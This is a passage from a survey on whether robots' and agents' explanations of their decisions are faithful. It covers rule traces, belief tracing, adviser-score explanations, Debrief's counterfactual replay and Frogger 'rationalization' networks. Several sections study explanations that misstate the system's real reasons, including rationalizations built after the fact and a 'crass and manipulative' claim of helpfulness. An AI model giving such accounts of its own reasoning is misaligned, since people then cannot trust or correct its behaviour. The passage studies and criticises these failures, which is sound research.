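In the other dialogues, the robot leaves out much of its reasoning. It raises its arms on request while holding a knife, then refuses to let go because "releasing it is unsafe." The rule behind this applies when the arms are up, the hand holds a knife, and a person is standing in front. From these conditions the robot infers possible harm, and therefore that the action is unsafe. It states only this final conclusion, though it could supply the rest if asked. The short answer is accurate about the cause it gives, which is all that Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz require, but the person has to ask again to find out that stepping aside would help.

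An omission does more damage when a person orders the robot to walk backward. The robot may do this if it has rear sensors to check the area or another reason to believe the area is safe, but it has neither. It answers that it cannot move back because it has no rear sensors, which Scheutz and colleagues call the most important reason. On the causal reading of faithfulness, this answer is incomplete because it does not mention that the robot also has no other reason to believe the area is safe, and giving it such a reason would also have changed the decision. A teacher who took the answer literally might buy a sensor when a trusted person could have told the robot that the way was clear. In the dialogue, the person does say that the area is safe, but the robot replies that it does not trust them.

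A faithful answer can mislead even when it omits nothing. Suppose a robot with a mobile base and no legs says that it can't do a squat because it does not know how. A person teaches it the steps: raise your arms, crouch down, stand up, lower your arms. The robot accepts each one. When the person then asks for a squat, the robot checks the new procedure and refuses at the second step, saying that it does not know how to crouch down. This is accurate, because the robot searched for a crouching procedure and found none. But it wrongly suggests that the person could solve the problem by teaching the robot to crouch. If the robot had stored the fact that it was incapable of crouching, it would have said "I cannot crouch down" instead.

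Scheutz and colleagues support these dialogues with videos of autonomous robots but report no measurements of the explanations. Explanations in such a system would be easy to test. Someone could record Ravenna's permission, or lower the arm with the knife, and see whether the robot then complies.

### Tracing a belief back through the rules

Mohan Sridharan and his collaborators program robots that rearrange objects on a table. The robots plan in a version of Answer Set Prolog, a logic-programming language. A solver looks for an answer set, a set of statements about the objects and actions at each time step that together satisfy all the program's rules. The robot treats the answer set as its beliefs and reads its plan from it.

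Mota and Sridharan (2020), in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, give the example of a robot that has to put a red cube on an orange one. Afterwards somebody asks why it did not pick up the purple cube at step 3. The robot answers by working backwards:

1. It looks for rules (axioms, in the paper's terms) that would forbid picking up the purple cube. One of them forbids picking up any object that is below another.
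2. It checks the rule's condition against the answer set and finds that the purple cube was below the blue cube at step 3.
3. It looks for what supports that belief, and finds that the blue cube was on the purple one.
4. It repeats the search until no further rule applies. Here it arrives at its own earlier action of putting the blue cube down.

The robot's reasoning steps form a tree, and the robot turns one path through it into an answer. The method can also reveal mistaken assumptions. In an example from Sridharan and Meadows, a robot explains why it believes an encyclopedia is in the study. It had assumed the book was in the library, then observed it in the study and concluded that the book had been there from the start.

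The robot learns some of the rules from its own experience. In Sridharan (2023), *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics*, a robot with a light arm fails to lift a heavy cup and learns that a light arm cannot lift heavy cups. It can then cite this rule, so the teacher has a chance to notice if the robot has learned it wrongly.

The guarantee is weaker when several branches of the tree would explain a belief, because Sridharan's robot uses only one of the shortest. Its rules forbid picking up an object that has another on top of it, and picking up an object while holding a different one. If the robot had been holding something at step 3, both rules would have ruled out the purple cube, but it would have mentioned only one. If it had mentioned only the blue cube on top, a person who then lifted that cube off would have been surprised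 to see the robot still refuse.

The tree is also a reconstruction. The robot builds it after the question arrives, from the rules and the answer set, and the tree shows that the belief follows from them. It does not record the order in which the solver tried things. That hardly matters for a why-question, but a robot that recited the tree in reply to "How did you work that out?" would be describing a neater process than the one that took place. (Debrief, an older system for simulated fighter pilots, went further and replayed the decision itself.)

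Sridharan tested the robot's answers to 800 questions about 200 plans in real scenes, and to as many in simulated scenes. The designer supplied the expected answer to each question. Precision was the share of statements in the robot's answer that were also in the expected answer, and recall was the share of expected statements that the robot included. For questions of the form "Why did you do that?" about real scenes, both were 95.3%. For a robot that lacked some of the rules and could not learn them, precision was 76.3% and recall 66.8%.

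The full system's high scores measure how closely its answers match those the designer expected, not how faithful they are. The simplest question asks the robot to describe its plan, which only requires reading the actions out of its own answer set. Yet the robot with missing rules reached only 78.5% precision on this question in real scenes. Since 49% of its plans for those scenes were incorrect, it probably described bad plans accurately and lost marks because the designer expected good ones. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to scoring a model against reasons that people wrote applies here, although this designer at least knew the rules. A test of faithfulness would compare each answer with the plan and rules that the robot actually had.

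### Turning votes into sentences

The rules in Rosie and DIARC either apply or don't. When a robot instead weighs many considerations, its decisions are harder to explain because every consideration contributes to them.

*WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) explains the choices of SemaFORR, a navigation program that steers an indoor robot without a map. At each step, SemaFORR first applies a few strict rules, such as heading for a target in plain view and keeping away from walls. If these leave several actions open, procedures called advisers, each with one aim, score each action from 0 to 10. SemaFORR adds up the scores, takes the action with the highest total and breaks ties at random.

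The explanation program, WHY, calculates how strongly each adviser favours the chosen action compared with the alternatives:

*t* = (*c* − *m*) / *s*,

where *c* is the adviser's score for the chosen action, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of its scores for all the actions. A *t* above 1.5 becomes "really want", and one between 0.75 and 1.5 becomes "want". Negative values become "don't want" and "really don't want" in the same way. WHY leaves out advisers whose *t* lies between −0.75 and 0.75.

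Korpan and colleagues work through an example with four advisers and four actions. The last column of this table comes from removing one adviser and adding up the scores they give for the others.

| Adviser and its aim | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | *t* for action 4 | Winner without this adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 | Action 3 |
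| ElbowRoom: get away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 | Tie of 3 and 4 |
| Convey: go to distant spots on well-used routes | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 | Action 4 |
| Explorer: go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 | Action 4 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | | |

Action 4, a long move forward, wins by one point. WHY's answer is that although the robot doesn't want to go somewhere it has been, it decided to move forward a lot because it wants to get close to the target. The stated reason passes the causal test, since action 3 would have won without Greedy. But the answer omits ElbowRoom, whose *t* of 0.71 is just below the cutoff. Without ElbowRoom, the robot would have chosen between actions 3 and 4 at random.

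The answer also names the wrong adviser as the opponent of action 4. It names Explorer, which scored action 4 low but scored the runner-up almost the same. It leaves out Convey, which scored the runner-up eight points higher and nearly changed the outcome. This happens because *t* compares an adviser's score for an action with that adviser's average, while the decision depended on the gap between the top two actions. If the companion asks "Why not action 3?", WHY uses a different formula that compares the two actions directly, and Convey would then appear in the answer.

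WHY also answers "How sure are you?", but its wording can misstate the scores. To measure agreement among the advisers, it computes 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the maximum points that the chosen action received. If the result is above 0.45, WHY reports that its reasons conflict. In the example, *p* is 22/40 and the result is about 0.50. If all four advisers had given the action 5.5 points, they would have agreed perfectly, but the total would be the same and WHY would still report a conflict.

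Korpan and colleagues ran WHY while a simulated robot travelled to 230 destinations on a 60-by-90-metre office floor, making 107,902 decisions. WHY took less than 3 milliseconds per explanation on average and produced 156,028 differently worded answers, at about the reading level of an American sixth-grader. The tests measured speed, variety and readability, but not faithfulness, and involved no human subjects. Faithfulness would be easy to test using the advisers' scores. For each explanation, a tester could remove the scores of each adviser it mentioned, one at a time, then do the same for those it left out, and count how often the robot's choice changed.

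The paper also proposes using WHY with other navigation programs. SemaFORR would run alongside the other program, and if the two chose different actions, WHY could still explain the other program's choice by citing any advisers that supported it. Those reasons would have played no part in the choice, so an explanation that would be roughly faithful for SemaFORR would be unfaithful for the other program. A person walking with the robot could not tell the difference from the explanation's wording.

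### What the symbols leave unsettled

All these robots rely on components whose workings are not recorded in the trace, such as Rosie's classifier for "red". Sridharan's robot first tries to work out by logic whether a stack of objects is stable. If that fails, a neural network labels the relevant part of the image. A belief that came from the network has no rule behind it, so the robot cannot trace it back any further. The robot also treats observations as certain once they are probable enough, so its answer that it "observed" the red cube below the blue one no longer shows any doubt.

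Explanations of movement have a similar gap. Sridharan and Meadows's robot plans which cell of a room to enter, while separate algorithms find the path and recognize objects on the way. The robot can explain from its trace why it went to the table, but not why it swung wide around a chair.

Whether the stored trace guarantees a faithful explanation depends on the question. If someone asks "Why the top shelf?", an answer that cites the glass label can be fully faithful because the robot's rules and labels determined the choice, even though a neural network produced the label. If they ask "Why did you think it was glass?", the trace shows only that the classifier labeled the cup as glass. If the robot also mentioned the cup's shine, it would be adding something that isn't in the trace.

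### Adding a language model

Template sentences are stiff, and systems from 2025 and 2026 use large language models to improve them. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a robot that inspects solid-state drive cases with a person. The robot stores facts about 18 past runs of the task in an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules of inference. A program turns the differences between two runs into a narrative, and a language model shortens it and puts it in easier words. At the most detailed setting, the average length fell from 1,789 words to 132.

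To check whether rewriting an explanation preserved its content, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues counted the words in the original and rewritten texts, ignoring very common ones, and calculated how similar the counts were. The average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they concluded that the explanations are "semantically faithful". Word counts can't support that conclusion because they ignore word order. "Plan A is faster than plan B" and "Plan B is faster than plan A" contain the same words, so a rewrite that reversed the comparison would get a perfect score. A stronger check would extract each claim from the rewritten text and look it up in the ontology. Even a perfect rewrite would be faithful only to the original narrative, which describes how two runs differed in time, number of tasks and cost, but not why the robot acted as it did in either run.

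The language model has a larger role in the design that Lindes and Skiker propose for a Soar agent. It translates both the questions and the answers, and can introduce errors in either. If it mistranslates a question, the robot may give a faithful answer to the wrong question. The language model also supplies general knowledge. Suppose a kitchen robot gets from it the claim that honey does not belong in the refrigerator, and stores this as a fact. The trace will correctly show that the robot relied on the fact, but not where the language model got it. As a safeguard, the Soar agent can check the language model's replies against its own knowledge of the kitchen or ask the person to confirm them. Lindes and Skiker tested parts of the language problem in small experiments with ChatGPT but have not yet built the whole system.

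*From Language to Action* (2026) makes a language model the robot's central decision-maker but keeps the memories of a cognitive architecture. Episodic memory holds past experiences, and working memory combines the text in front of the language model with a scratchpad, where the model can note observations and its reasoning during planning. A robot like this could answer a question by reading word for word from its scratchpad, but no explicit rule connects the notes to the action. The language model processes the notes along with the rest of its input and selects an action through computations in its weights, so a note can be in the scratchpad without having affected the action. It is fairly safe to assume that stored structures determined DIARC's refusal to hand over the mug, but the same assumption about this kind of robot needs separate evidence.

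A vision-language-action model may keep no written record of its reasoning. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) looks for symbolic content in such a network's hidden representations, so that a cognitive architecture can use it. A probe is typically a small classifier that reads a network's activations. If it classifies a drawer as open, the architecture can store that as a fact and cite it when the teacher asks why the robot reached inside. But the network may carry this information without using it to move the arm, and only a test like Geiger and colleagues' activation swaps could settle whether the network uses it.

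## Explanations found by replaying the decision

A robot without a usable trace can still look for its reasons by experiment. It recalls the situation in which it decided, decides again with one fact removed, and checks whether its choice changes. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, which used this method to explain the choices of TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot. Like Rosie, TacAir-Soar runs on Soar.

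### How Debrief found its reasons

In Johnson's example, the pilot flies a patrol and spots an unknown aircraft, or bogey, on its radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the bogey is hostile, and the pilot shoots it down. Afterwards, a user reads a summary of the mission on a screen and selects the sentence "I started using my weapons" to ask for the reason. Debrief then goes through these steps:

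1. It recalls the decision and the contents of the pilot's working memory at the time.
2. It copies that state into a "mental simulation", which it disconnects from the flight simulator, and runs the pilot's own rules on it. If the pilot again chooses to use its weapons, Debrief continues.
3. It removes one attribute from the state and runs the rules again. If the pilot now makes a different choice, the attribute is significant.
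4. If a significant attribute is an object with attributes of its own, as the bogey is, Debrief removes those one at a time too.
5. It analyses any different choice that came up in the same way, so that it can also report what the pilot might have done instead.
6. It reports the significant attributes.

One reason Debrief gave was that the pilot had already selected a path to intercept the bogey. Debrief added that under slightly different circumstances, the pilot would have flown toward the bogey to reduce the distance.

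Explaining this decision took seven simulations of altered states. Two showed that the bogey mattered, and five identified which of its attributes did. The number is low because Soar compiles a new rule from each simulation. After the first one, Debrief has a rule that predicts the use of weapons whenever the bogey is hostile, the rules of engagement allow an attack, and a few other conditions hold. If removing something from the state leaves these conditions in place, the rule predicts the result and Debrief can skip the simulation.

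In a typical run, Debrief stores several hundred memory rules for recalling past states. Johnson considers this more efficient than keeping a full trace, which would have to record more than 6,000 rule firings. This comparison covers storage but not the computation needed for the seven simulations, each of which fires rules of its own.

### An explanation that is its own test

Debrief finds its answer by running counterfactual tests, changing one fact at a time. For most of the robots described so far, a tester would have to run such tests afterward to check the answer. Debrief reports an attribute only if removing it changed the choice, and leaves one out only if removing it made no difference. It therefore meets both conditions of the causal reading, but only for the attributes its designer set it to record.

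The tests examine the replayed decision, so their results apply to the original decision only if the replay starts from the same situation and uses the same knowledge and decision procedure. The check in step 2 detects a replay that ends in a different choice, but it can't detect one that reaches the same choice for a different reason.

Replay also leaves out details that would clutter a trace. According to Johnson, explanations based on traces of rule firings tend to fail because they contain too much about the implementation and too little about the subject. Debrief only observes which facts go in and which choice comes out. If a programmer split one of the pilot's rules into three, a trace would get longer, but removing any given fact would still have the same effect on the choice. Debrief could not have read the rules in any case, because Soar does not let a program inspect them. However,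 replay doesn't show the steps between the facts and the choice, so it doesn't answer "How did you decide?"

### A red block in the bin

Suppose a robot clears blocks off a table. Its teacher has told it that small red blocks go in the bin and all others go on the shelf. The robot puts a block in the bin, and the teacher asks why. The robot recalls that the block was red, small, scratched, and next to a green block.

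The table's second column shows what happens when the robot replays the decision with only this rule. The third column shows the same for a robot that has also learned a second rule, that scratched blocks go in the bin.

| Facts removed | First rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bin | Bin |
| Red | Shelf | Bin |
| Small | Shelf | Bin |
| Scratched | Bin | Bin |
| Beside a green block | Bin | Bin |
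| Red and small | Shelf | Bin |
| Red and scratched | Shelf | Shelf |
| Small and scratched | Shelf | Shelf |

With only the first rule, removing "red" or "small" changes the choice, but removing either of the other facts does not. The robot answers, "Because it is red and small," which is faithful.

With both rules, removing any one fact doesn't change the decision. Without "red", the block still goes in the bin because it is scratched, and without "scratched", it still goes there because it is small and red. A robot that removed only one fact at a time would therefore find no reason for the choice, even though there were two.

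To fix this, the robot has to remove more than one fact at a time. There are six possible pairs. Removing any of the three that include the green block, which the table omits, doesn't change the choice. Removing either of two other pairs does, and each of these contains one fact from each rule. From these two pairs the robot can work out its sufficient reasons, which are the minimal sets of facts that include at least one fact from each pair. These are "scratched", which is in both pairs, and "red and small", which has one fact in each.

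For *n* facts, there are *n* single removals, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 sets in all. With 20 facts, the robot needs 20 tests for the single facts, 210 with pairs included, and 1,350 with sets of three as well. Testing every set would take more than a million tests. As long as removing facts can only switch rules off, the robot never has to remove more facts at once than there are separate reasons. Pairs are therefore enough for two reasons, however many facts each contains.

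Programmers have a faster method for a similar problem, finding the part of an input that makes a program crash. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes this method, delta debugging, which splits the input in half and continues with a half that still causes the crash. If neither half does, it tries smaller pieces. *A Delta Debugger for ILP Query Execution* gives a limit of 2 log₂ *n* tests if a single element causes the crash, or about nine for 20 facts. The worst case is *n*² + 3*n* tests, or 460 for 20 facts.

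But this method works poorly when either of two reasons is enough for the choice. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists as a core assumption that no two separate sets each cause the failure on their own. *DD-CAM* (2026), which uses delta debugging to explain image classifiers, reports only one minimal set even where several exist. The block robot would report either "scratched" or "red and small", depending on the order of its tests. If it reported "scratched" and the teacher sanded the block smooth, the robot would still put the block in the bin because it is red and small.

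"Because it is red and scratched" names two features that changed the robot's choice when they were changed together, but it sounds as if the block had to have both. A better answer is "It is small and red, and it is also scratched. Either would have been enough." Even this answer includes a rule that played no part if the robot stops at the first rule that applies, and replaying the decision cannot show by itself whether the robot does this.

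### When the teacher has taught something since

In Johnson's setting, nobody teaches the pilot anything between the mission and the questions. But a robot that is being taught may learn something new at any time, and its teacher often asks "why" in the middle of a lesson.

Suppose on Monday the block robot knows only the rule about small red blocks, and puts the block in the bin. On Tuesday the teacher withdraws that rule and teaches the one about scratched blocks. On Wednesday she asks, "Why did you put that block in the bin on Monday?" The robot recalls Monday's scene perfectly, but replays it with its current rules. The block goes in the bin again, and it goes to the shelf only when "scratched" is removed. The robot answers, "Because it was scratched," though on Monday it had no rule about scratches.

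The check in step 2 misses this error because the old and new rules lead to the same choice. If the teacher had instead taught the robot to put red blocks on the shelf, the replay would have ended at the shelf. The check would then at least have detected that replaying the decision could not explain Monday's choice.

A Soar robot can easily make this kind of error because its episodic memory gives back the scene but not the rules and definitions it had then, so it replays the scene with its current ones. Debrief's compiled rules could cause the opposite error. A rule compiled on Monday would still predict Monday's choice after Tuesday's lesson, and the robot would skip the simulation that would reveal the change. To avoid this, the robot would have to discard a compiled rule whenever its teacher changed something the rule depends on.

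To answer about the old decision by replay, the robot must have stored several things:

- The scene as it represented it at the time, including the labels from its classifiers. If it keeps only the camera image, a classifier that has since seen more examples of "red" may label the block differently.
- Its goal and the instruction it was following.
- The rules and definitions it had then. It doesn't need a full copy for every decision. It can record when it learned each rule and when the teacher withdrew it, then switch rules on and off to match the date. Rules that it compiled from later lessons have to be off too.
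- The weights of any trained network that took part in the decision. A lesson that training has spread across the weights can't be switched off separately, so the robot needs a copy from before the training.
- Any random numbers it used, for instance to break a tie.

A trace that the robot wrote while deciding avoids most of this work, because later lessons do not alter it.

The teacher may also want to know how the robot would decide now. Asking "Why did you do that?" helps her find out what went wrong on Monday, while asking "Why would you do that now?" helps her check whether Tuesday's lesson worked. If the faithful answers differ, the robot can give both: "I put it there because it was small and red. Now I would put it there because it is scratched." A robot that has not kept its old rules can use replay to answer only the second question, and it should say so instead of giving its current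 reason as if it were the original one.

### Faulty memories and impossible scenes

Even with the right rules, a replay can start from the wrong state. Debrief saves the state only after the pilot has selected an action, and by then the action may have changed it. The block robot's memory might show the block already in the bin, leaving nothing to do in the replay. In such a case, Debrief recalls the previous state and looks for a mixture of the two in which the pilot makes the original choice. This can reproduce the choice, but Debrief accepts any mixture that does so, and the pilot may make the choice for the wrong reason.

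Debrief records only the attributes that its designer listed, so it can't detect that any other fact mattered. It may also miss reasons that depend on something being absent. If a robot picked up a block because nothing was on top of it, there may be no stored fact to remove. Johnson's remedy is to store an explicit value for missing information, such as "unknown". The block robot could similarly store "nothing on top".

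Later developers adopted only part of Debrief's design. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt write in *Explaining Agent Behavior* that Debrief was closely tied to the agent it explained and slowed it down. They built a separate program that reconstructs the situation from outside the agent, and accepted that it would be less closely connected to the agent's internals. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, describe an army training game whose simulated soldiers answer questions about their platoon from logged states. The game recalls past states as Debrief does but runs no "what if" simulations. Its developers removed the explanations for smaller units, partly because those explanations revealed behaviour that departed from army doctrine.

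Removing a fact can also create a scene that could not exist. If the robot deletes "the blue block is on the red one" but keeps "the red block is below the blue one", its scene contradicts itself. If it deletes a block's colour, the scene contains a block with no colour. When an attribute was deleted in TacAir-Soar, the simulated pilot often worked it out again and sometimes could not continue, so Debrief had to watch for both. The block robot might look at the block again or ask its teacher what colour it is. Neither reaction shows whether colour mattered to the choice. If the robot counted such reactions as changed choices, it would report reasons that it never had. Delta debugging has a separate outcome, "unresolved", for tests of this kind.

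The robot could replace a fact instead of deleting it, for example by making the red block blue. The scene is then possible, but the robot may have to try several colours, which multiplies the number of tests. *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation*, a 2026 paper about a library robot, restricts the changes to pairs of states such as open and closed, or moved and not moved. The robot makes one of these changes in its map, replans its route and compares the costs of the two paths. A person could physically make most of these changes, by opening a door or moving a chair.

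### Replay in recent robots

Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, place questions such as "Why did you do this instead of that?" at the highest of three levels of causal reasoning, which are seeing, doing and imagining. These questions require imagining because the robot has to work out what would have happened in a situation that did not occur.

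*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a system that answers such questions for robots that run on behaviour trees, which are branching arrangements of checks and actions that the robot works through in a fixed order. In the main example, a simulated robot shows a person a sequence of symbols to repeat from memory. If a carer asks why the robot ended the exercise instead of showing the sequence again, the system could answer that the person's frustration was at 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence.

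The robot saves snapshots as it runs. To answer a question, it restores the relevant one and changes one variable at a time, trying each of the variable's other values. If none of these changes leads to the alternative in the question, it tries pairs and then larger sets. With *N* variables that each have *R* other values, there are C(*N*, *D*) × *R*ᴰ combinations for sets of size *D*, where C(*N*, *D*) is the number of ways to choose *D* variables. A causal model updates the rest of the scene after each change. If the robot lowers the value for the person's attention, for instance, the model also updates their engagement. This keeps the scene coherent if the model is accurate.

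In one of the paper's smaller examples, a variable is true only if two others are both true, and both are false. No single change makes it true, so the search tries pairs of changes and returns the explanation that the variable was false because the first was false and the second was false. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't show the listener that either reason alone would have been enough.

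To test the system, Love and colleagues changed one variable at the start of a run and asked the robot to explain the first difference in its behaviour. The behaviour changed in 687 of 1,800 such comparisons with randomly generated trees and in 196 of 200 with the memory exercise. Whenever it changed, the robot's explanations included the variable they had changed. In the memory exercise, the robot took about half a second to answer on average. Two fairly small language models that received the same information named the right variable in only 6% to 53% of runs, depending on the model and prompt.

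The perfect score is not very impressive, because the researchers had changed only one variable. Changing it back should restore the original behaviour, and a search that tries every variable should find it if the causal model is right. The model also matched the rules of the simulation more closely than a model of a real person would match that person. The tests show that the search works, but they do not cover the harder case in which either of two reasons would be enough on its own. In the memory exercise, the robot found an average of 9.7 explanations per question, and as many as 37, so it would still have to choose which ones to give.

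A language model can also choose which replays to run. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) connected language models to a driving simulator that let the models remove a vehicle or change what it did, then see how the others reacted. Across ten scenarios, five models' explanations scored 7.7% to 17.8% higher for correctness with the simulator. Another language model gave these scores. For each question, the researchers reported the best-scoring explanation from up to ten rounds, which would raise the scores even if the simulator didn't help.

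Love and colleagues assume that the robot always makes the same choice in the same situation. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method for software agents whose choices can vary. The method keeps the history before a decision fixed, edits only what the model sees at that point, and compares samples of the model's choices from the original and edited versions. The block robot could use the same method, which might show, for example, that it chooses the bin in 19 of 20 replays with the label "red" and in 3 of 20 without it.

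If a network decides directly from camera images, removing an object from the scene means making a new image. *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic images to help vision-language-action models recover from disturbances. Its system runs the model on these images to find the smallest set of displaced objects that it must put back before the model can continue. On a set of long tasks with disturbances, the system raised one model's average success rate from 43.5% to 88.2%. The model evidently responds to synthetic images well enough for planning, which is encouraging for explanation by replay. But the imagined movements stop shortly before the arm reaches an object, so they could not explain how the robot grips anything.

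Removing the instruction is easier, since the image can stay the same. *InstructMove* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model on 100 fixed scenes and varied only the words. The model could use a new description to find a different object, but it often grasped something even when the instruction gave it no valid target. If its teacher asks, "Why did you pick up the cup and not the bowl?", the answer "Because you told me to" may well be faithful. The same answer can be false when she asks why it picked up anything at all, because the robot might have picked something up without being told to.

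## Explanations modelled on what a person would say

Traces and replays are both meant to recover the computation behind a decision. Some researchers have argued that a program talking to ordinary users should instead give them an explanation they can follow and find reasonable, even if the program reached its decision in another way.

### A separate explanation for the user

The argument began with expert systems, programs such as MYCIN that apply specialists' rules to a problem. In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), Wick and Thompson objected that these programs' explanations were little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained the programs far better than the people who used them. Engineers need those steps to find a faulty rule, but to help a user, the program may have to reorganize the reasoning and add information it didn't use. Wick and Thompson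 therefore treated explanation as a separate problem that needs its own process and extra knowledge. They set out the full model in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992).

*A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, by Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, describes REX, a system that explains an expert system's conclusions without changing the expert system. After the expert system reaches a conclusion, REX uses its own knowledge of the subject to build a causal chain from the input data to that conclusion.

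Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, defends this approach by pointing to human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and, when asked, fill the gaps with other knowledge, such as textbook material. Wick suggests that this may be partly why human explanations are good. If a program's own method is too complicated for a user, the explainer could present a simpler one instead. Wick adds that when a program learns from experience, an explainer that tries to justify a learned rule may find exceptions that the learning missed. This would help a robot like Rosie, which generalizes from a few examples.

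Kühn and Birk (1993) went further in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* and ignored the trace altogether. Their tool, RIETO, explains plans for cutting metal parts. If a user asks why a plan calls for a cutting insert of size 15, RIETO collects the rules about insert size, keeps those that apply to this part and agree with the plan, and presents the most specific one, which the planner may never have used. In their example, the rule is to use a square insert of size 15 for cuts with a medium chip section. The user can also ask for the rule's source, which is a textbook on lathing.

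Kühn and Birk ask whether such an explanation deceives the user. They concede that a developer needs the trace, but argue that the user mainly wants to know how good the plan is. The planner probably had to ignore some relevant knowledge to find any plan, while RIETO can apply all its knowledge to one feature of the plan and can even criticize it.

This is a fair answer for a machinist who has to accept or reject a plan, though RIETO's answers favour the plan more than one would expect from the argument. If at least one rule supports the plan, the answer to "Why?" omits any rules against it, and the machinist has to ask "Why not?" to see them. The answer also doesn't help the machinist predict what the planner will do with the next part.

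Moore and Paris (1991) disagreed. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* lists fidelity first. They argued that users would trust an explanation only if it accurately reflected the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the explainer had to work from the same knowledge that solved the problem. They also required natural wording and sensitivity to what the user already knows, so they evidently thought that an explanation could be both accurate and readable. Barzilay and colleagues objected that REX repeats much of the expert system's reasoning, and that the framework Moore and Paris worked on requires developers to supply so much extra knowledge that few adopted it. Their own system fills in a second, simpler representation for explanations while it reasons.

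### A network that talks like a Frogger player

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) openly dropped the requirement that explanations be accurate. They define rationalization as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. People are often not fully aware of why they act and make up plausible reasons when pressed, yet listeners still learn something from these answers. Ehsan and colleagues wanted software agents and robots to give answers of this kind.

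The agent learned to play the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river full of floating logs. It used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that stores an estimate of how much reward will follow each move in each situation. The agent picks the move with the highest estimate. A literal answer to "Why did you go right?" would be that going right had the highest estimated reward, which is true but of little use to most people.

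To get better answers, the researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud while they played. The players matched their own remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers then wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for any situation in the game, so that they had a correct answer to compare with. They then trained a type of neural network used to translate between languages. It took in the board before the move, the move, and the board afterwards, and produced a sentence.

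They tested the network on three maps with different amounts of traffic and logs. They matched each sentence it produced to the most similar sentence in the grammar, then checked whether that match came from the expected rule.

| Share of the map filled with cars and logs | Network | Always using the most common rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
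| 75% | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

The network had clearly learned what a player would say and when. But these figures measure agreement with the grammar, and neither the grammar nor the network's input contains anything about the agent's stored values. So a second agent with different values would get the same explanation whenever it made the same move on the same board. The input even includes the board after the move, which the agent had not seen when it decided.

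In a second experiment, 53 people imagined living in a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch food across a dangerous field. They watched three robots behave identically, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. One robot gave rationalizations, one only stated its action ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical values. For satisfaction, the rationalizing robot was ranked first most often, the action-stating robot second most often, and the robot that displayed numbers third most often. All three differences were statistically significant. One participant said that the rationalizing robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot."

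Neither of the other robots gave a reason in ordinary words, so the experiment can't show that people prefer a rationalization to a faithful explanation that is equally easy to read. Ehsan and colleagues write that rationalizations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process" but must still give some insight into what the agent is doing, which neither experiment measured. They accept that users who need more accuracy may also need another kind of explanation.

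### Reasons from outside the agent's window

In a later, larger study, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected explanations of more than 2,000 moves from 60 players and trained the network directly on the players' words, without a grammar. They built a focused version that received only the seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, which was all the agent needed to play well, while a complete version received the whole board.

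For one move to the right, the focused version produced an explanation about cars to the left and in front. The complete version produced the explanation that the frog would be more centred and have more time to react to cars from either side. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, write that the focused version reflects what the agent is considering. They expected the complete version to draw on information that the agent's algorithm does not consider.

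The researchers showed both kinds of answer to 65 people. Most preferred the complete version when asked which gave them more confidence in the agent (48 to 15), which they would want from a companion robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17), and which they would want from one that had done something unexpected (45 to 18). Participants liked the detail and the apparent planning. Several wanted it for repairs, and one hoped to "fix a problem within that reasoning". But an agent that looks up values for a small window has no such reasoning to fix, and the moves in the videos were chosen by human players, not by the agent. The focused answers may also be unfaithful, since a car can be inside the window without affecting the move.

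### Causes, purposes and norms

In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold and colleagues call rationalizations constructed after the fact "highly problematic" for robots that share spaces with people. They want a social robot's explanations to represent its operation accurately in three respects:

- Causes: how the robot came to act as it did, including what it took the situation to be.
- Purposes: what it was trying to achieve. A stated purpose also commits the robot to something, since listeners will expect it to go on pursuing that purpose.
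- Norms: which social rules it took into account, especially if it broke one.

A robot with a low battery may stand still because a child is in front of its charging station. If it does not mention the obstacle, people will see only a robot that failed to recharge. Arnold and colleagues consider it "crass and manipulative" for a robot that hurts someone to answer "I'm just trying to help" when no representation of helping guides what it does.

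They demonstrate their alternative with a simulated robot that shops for its owner. It can afford a pair of glasses or a watch but not both. One rule tells it to leave with as many things as possible, and a more important rule forbids leaving with anything unpaid. When someone asks why it did not leave with everything, it finds the best plan for doing so, compares the rules that plan would break with those its actual plan broke, and answers that leaving with everything would have broken more important rules.

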